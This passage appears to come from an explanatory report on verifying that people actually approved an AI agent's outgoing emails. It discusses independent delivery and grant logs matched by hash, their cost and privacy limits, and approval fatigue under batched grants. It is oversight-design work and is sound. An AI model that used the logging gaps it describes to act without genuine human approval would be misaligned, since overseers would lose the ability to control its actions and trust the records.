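Ordinary logging is often good enough for finding bugs, and a firm may reasonably prefer it because it is cheaper. A firm that doesn't want to keep independent records can make a smaller claim, such as "our agent's interface is configured to ask for confirmation before sending an email", which the configuration in State A could support. Independent records matter when the firm wants others to believe that people actually approved every email.

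The cost depends on what the firm already runs. Many companies already have a mail gateway and an authorization server, so they would mainly need to keep the logs and match them. A program could match most deliveries to grants by recipient and hash, and people would look into the exceptions. The method would be harder to apply to an agent that uses dozens of services, because each kind of important action needs a record that the agent doesn't write. Zhao hasn't measured the cost or tested the method. The proposed test is to plant known violations in complete records, delete parts of the records, and count correct verdicts, false accusations and the time each check takes.

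A second record also creates a privacy problem because the delivery log lists who received documents from the firm. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields that the decision rule needs, and limiting who can read them and for how long. For P-7, the gateway can store an attachment's hash instead of the document, but anyone who has both the log and a copy of the document can still hash the copy and find out who received it. With short retention, a firm that discovers an incident late, as Anthropic did, may have already deleted the logs it needs to reach a verdict.

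Asking a person to approve every email separately might make oversight worse, because people may pay less attention as requests multiply, which happened with Claude Code's users. P-7 therefore allows one grant to cover several documents for the same recipient. Zhao argues that such a grant can still be checked because it lists each document's hash.

Batches reduce interruptions, but a person who approves forty documents at once may read none of them carefully. The documents also have to be finished before approval, because any later edit changes the hash and requires a new approval. With either method, the grant log can show that Alvarez approved a particular file for a particular recipient, but not whether Alvarez opened or understood it.
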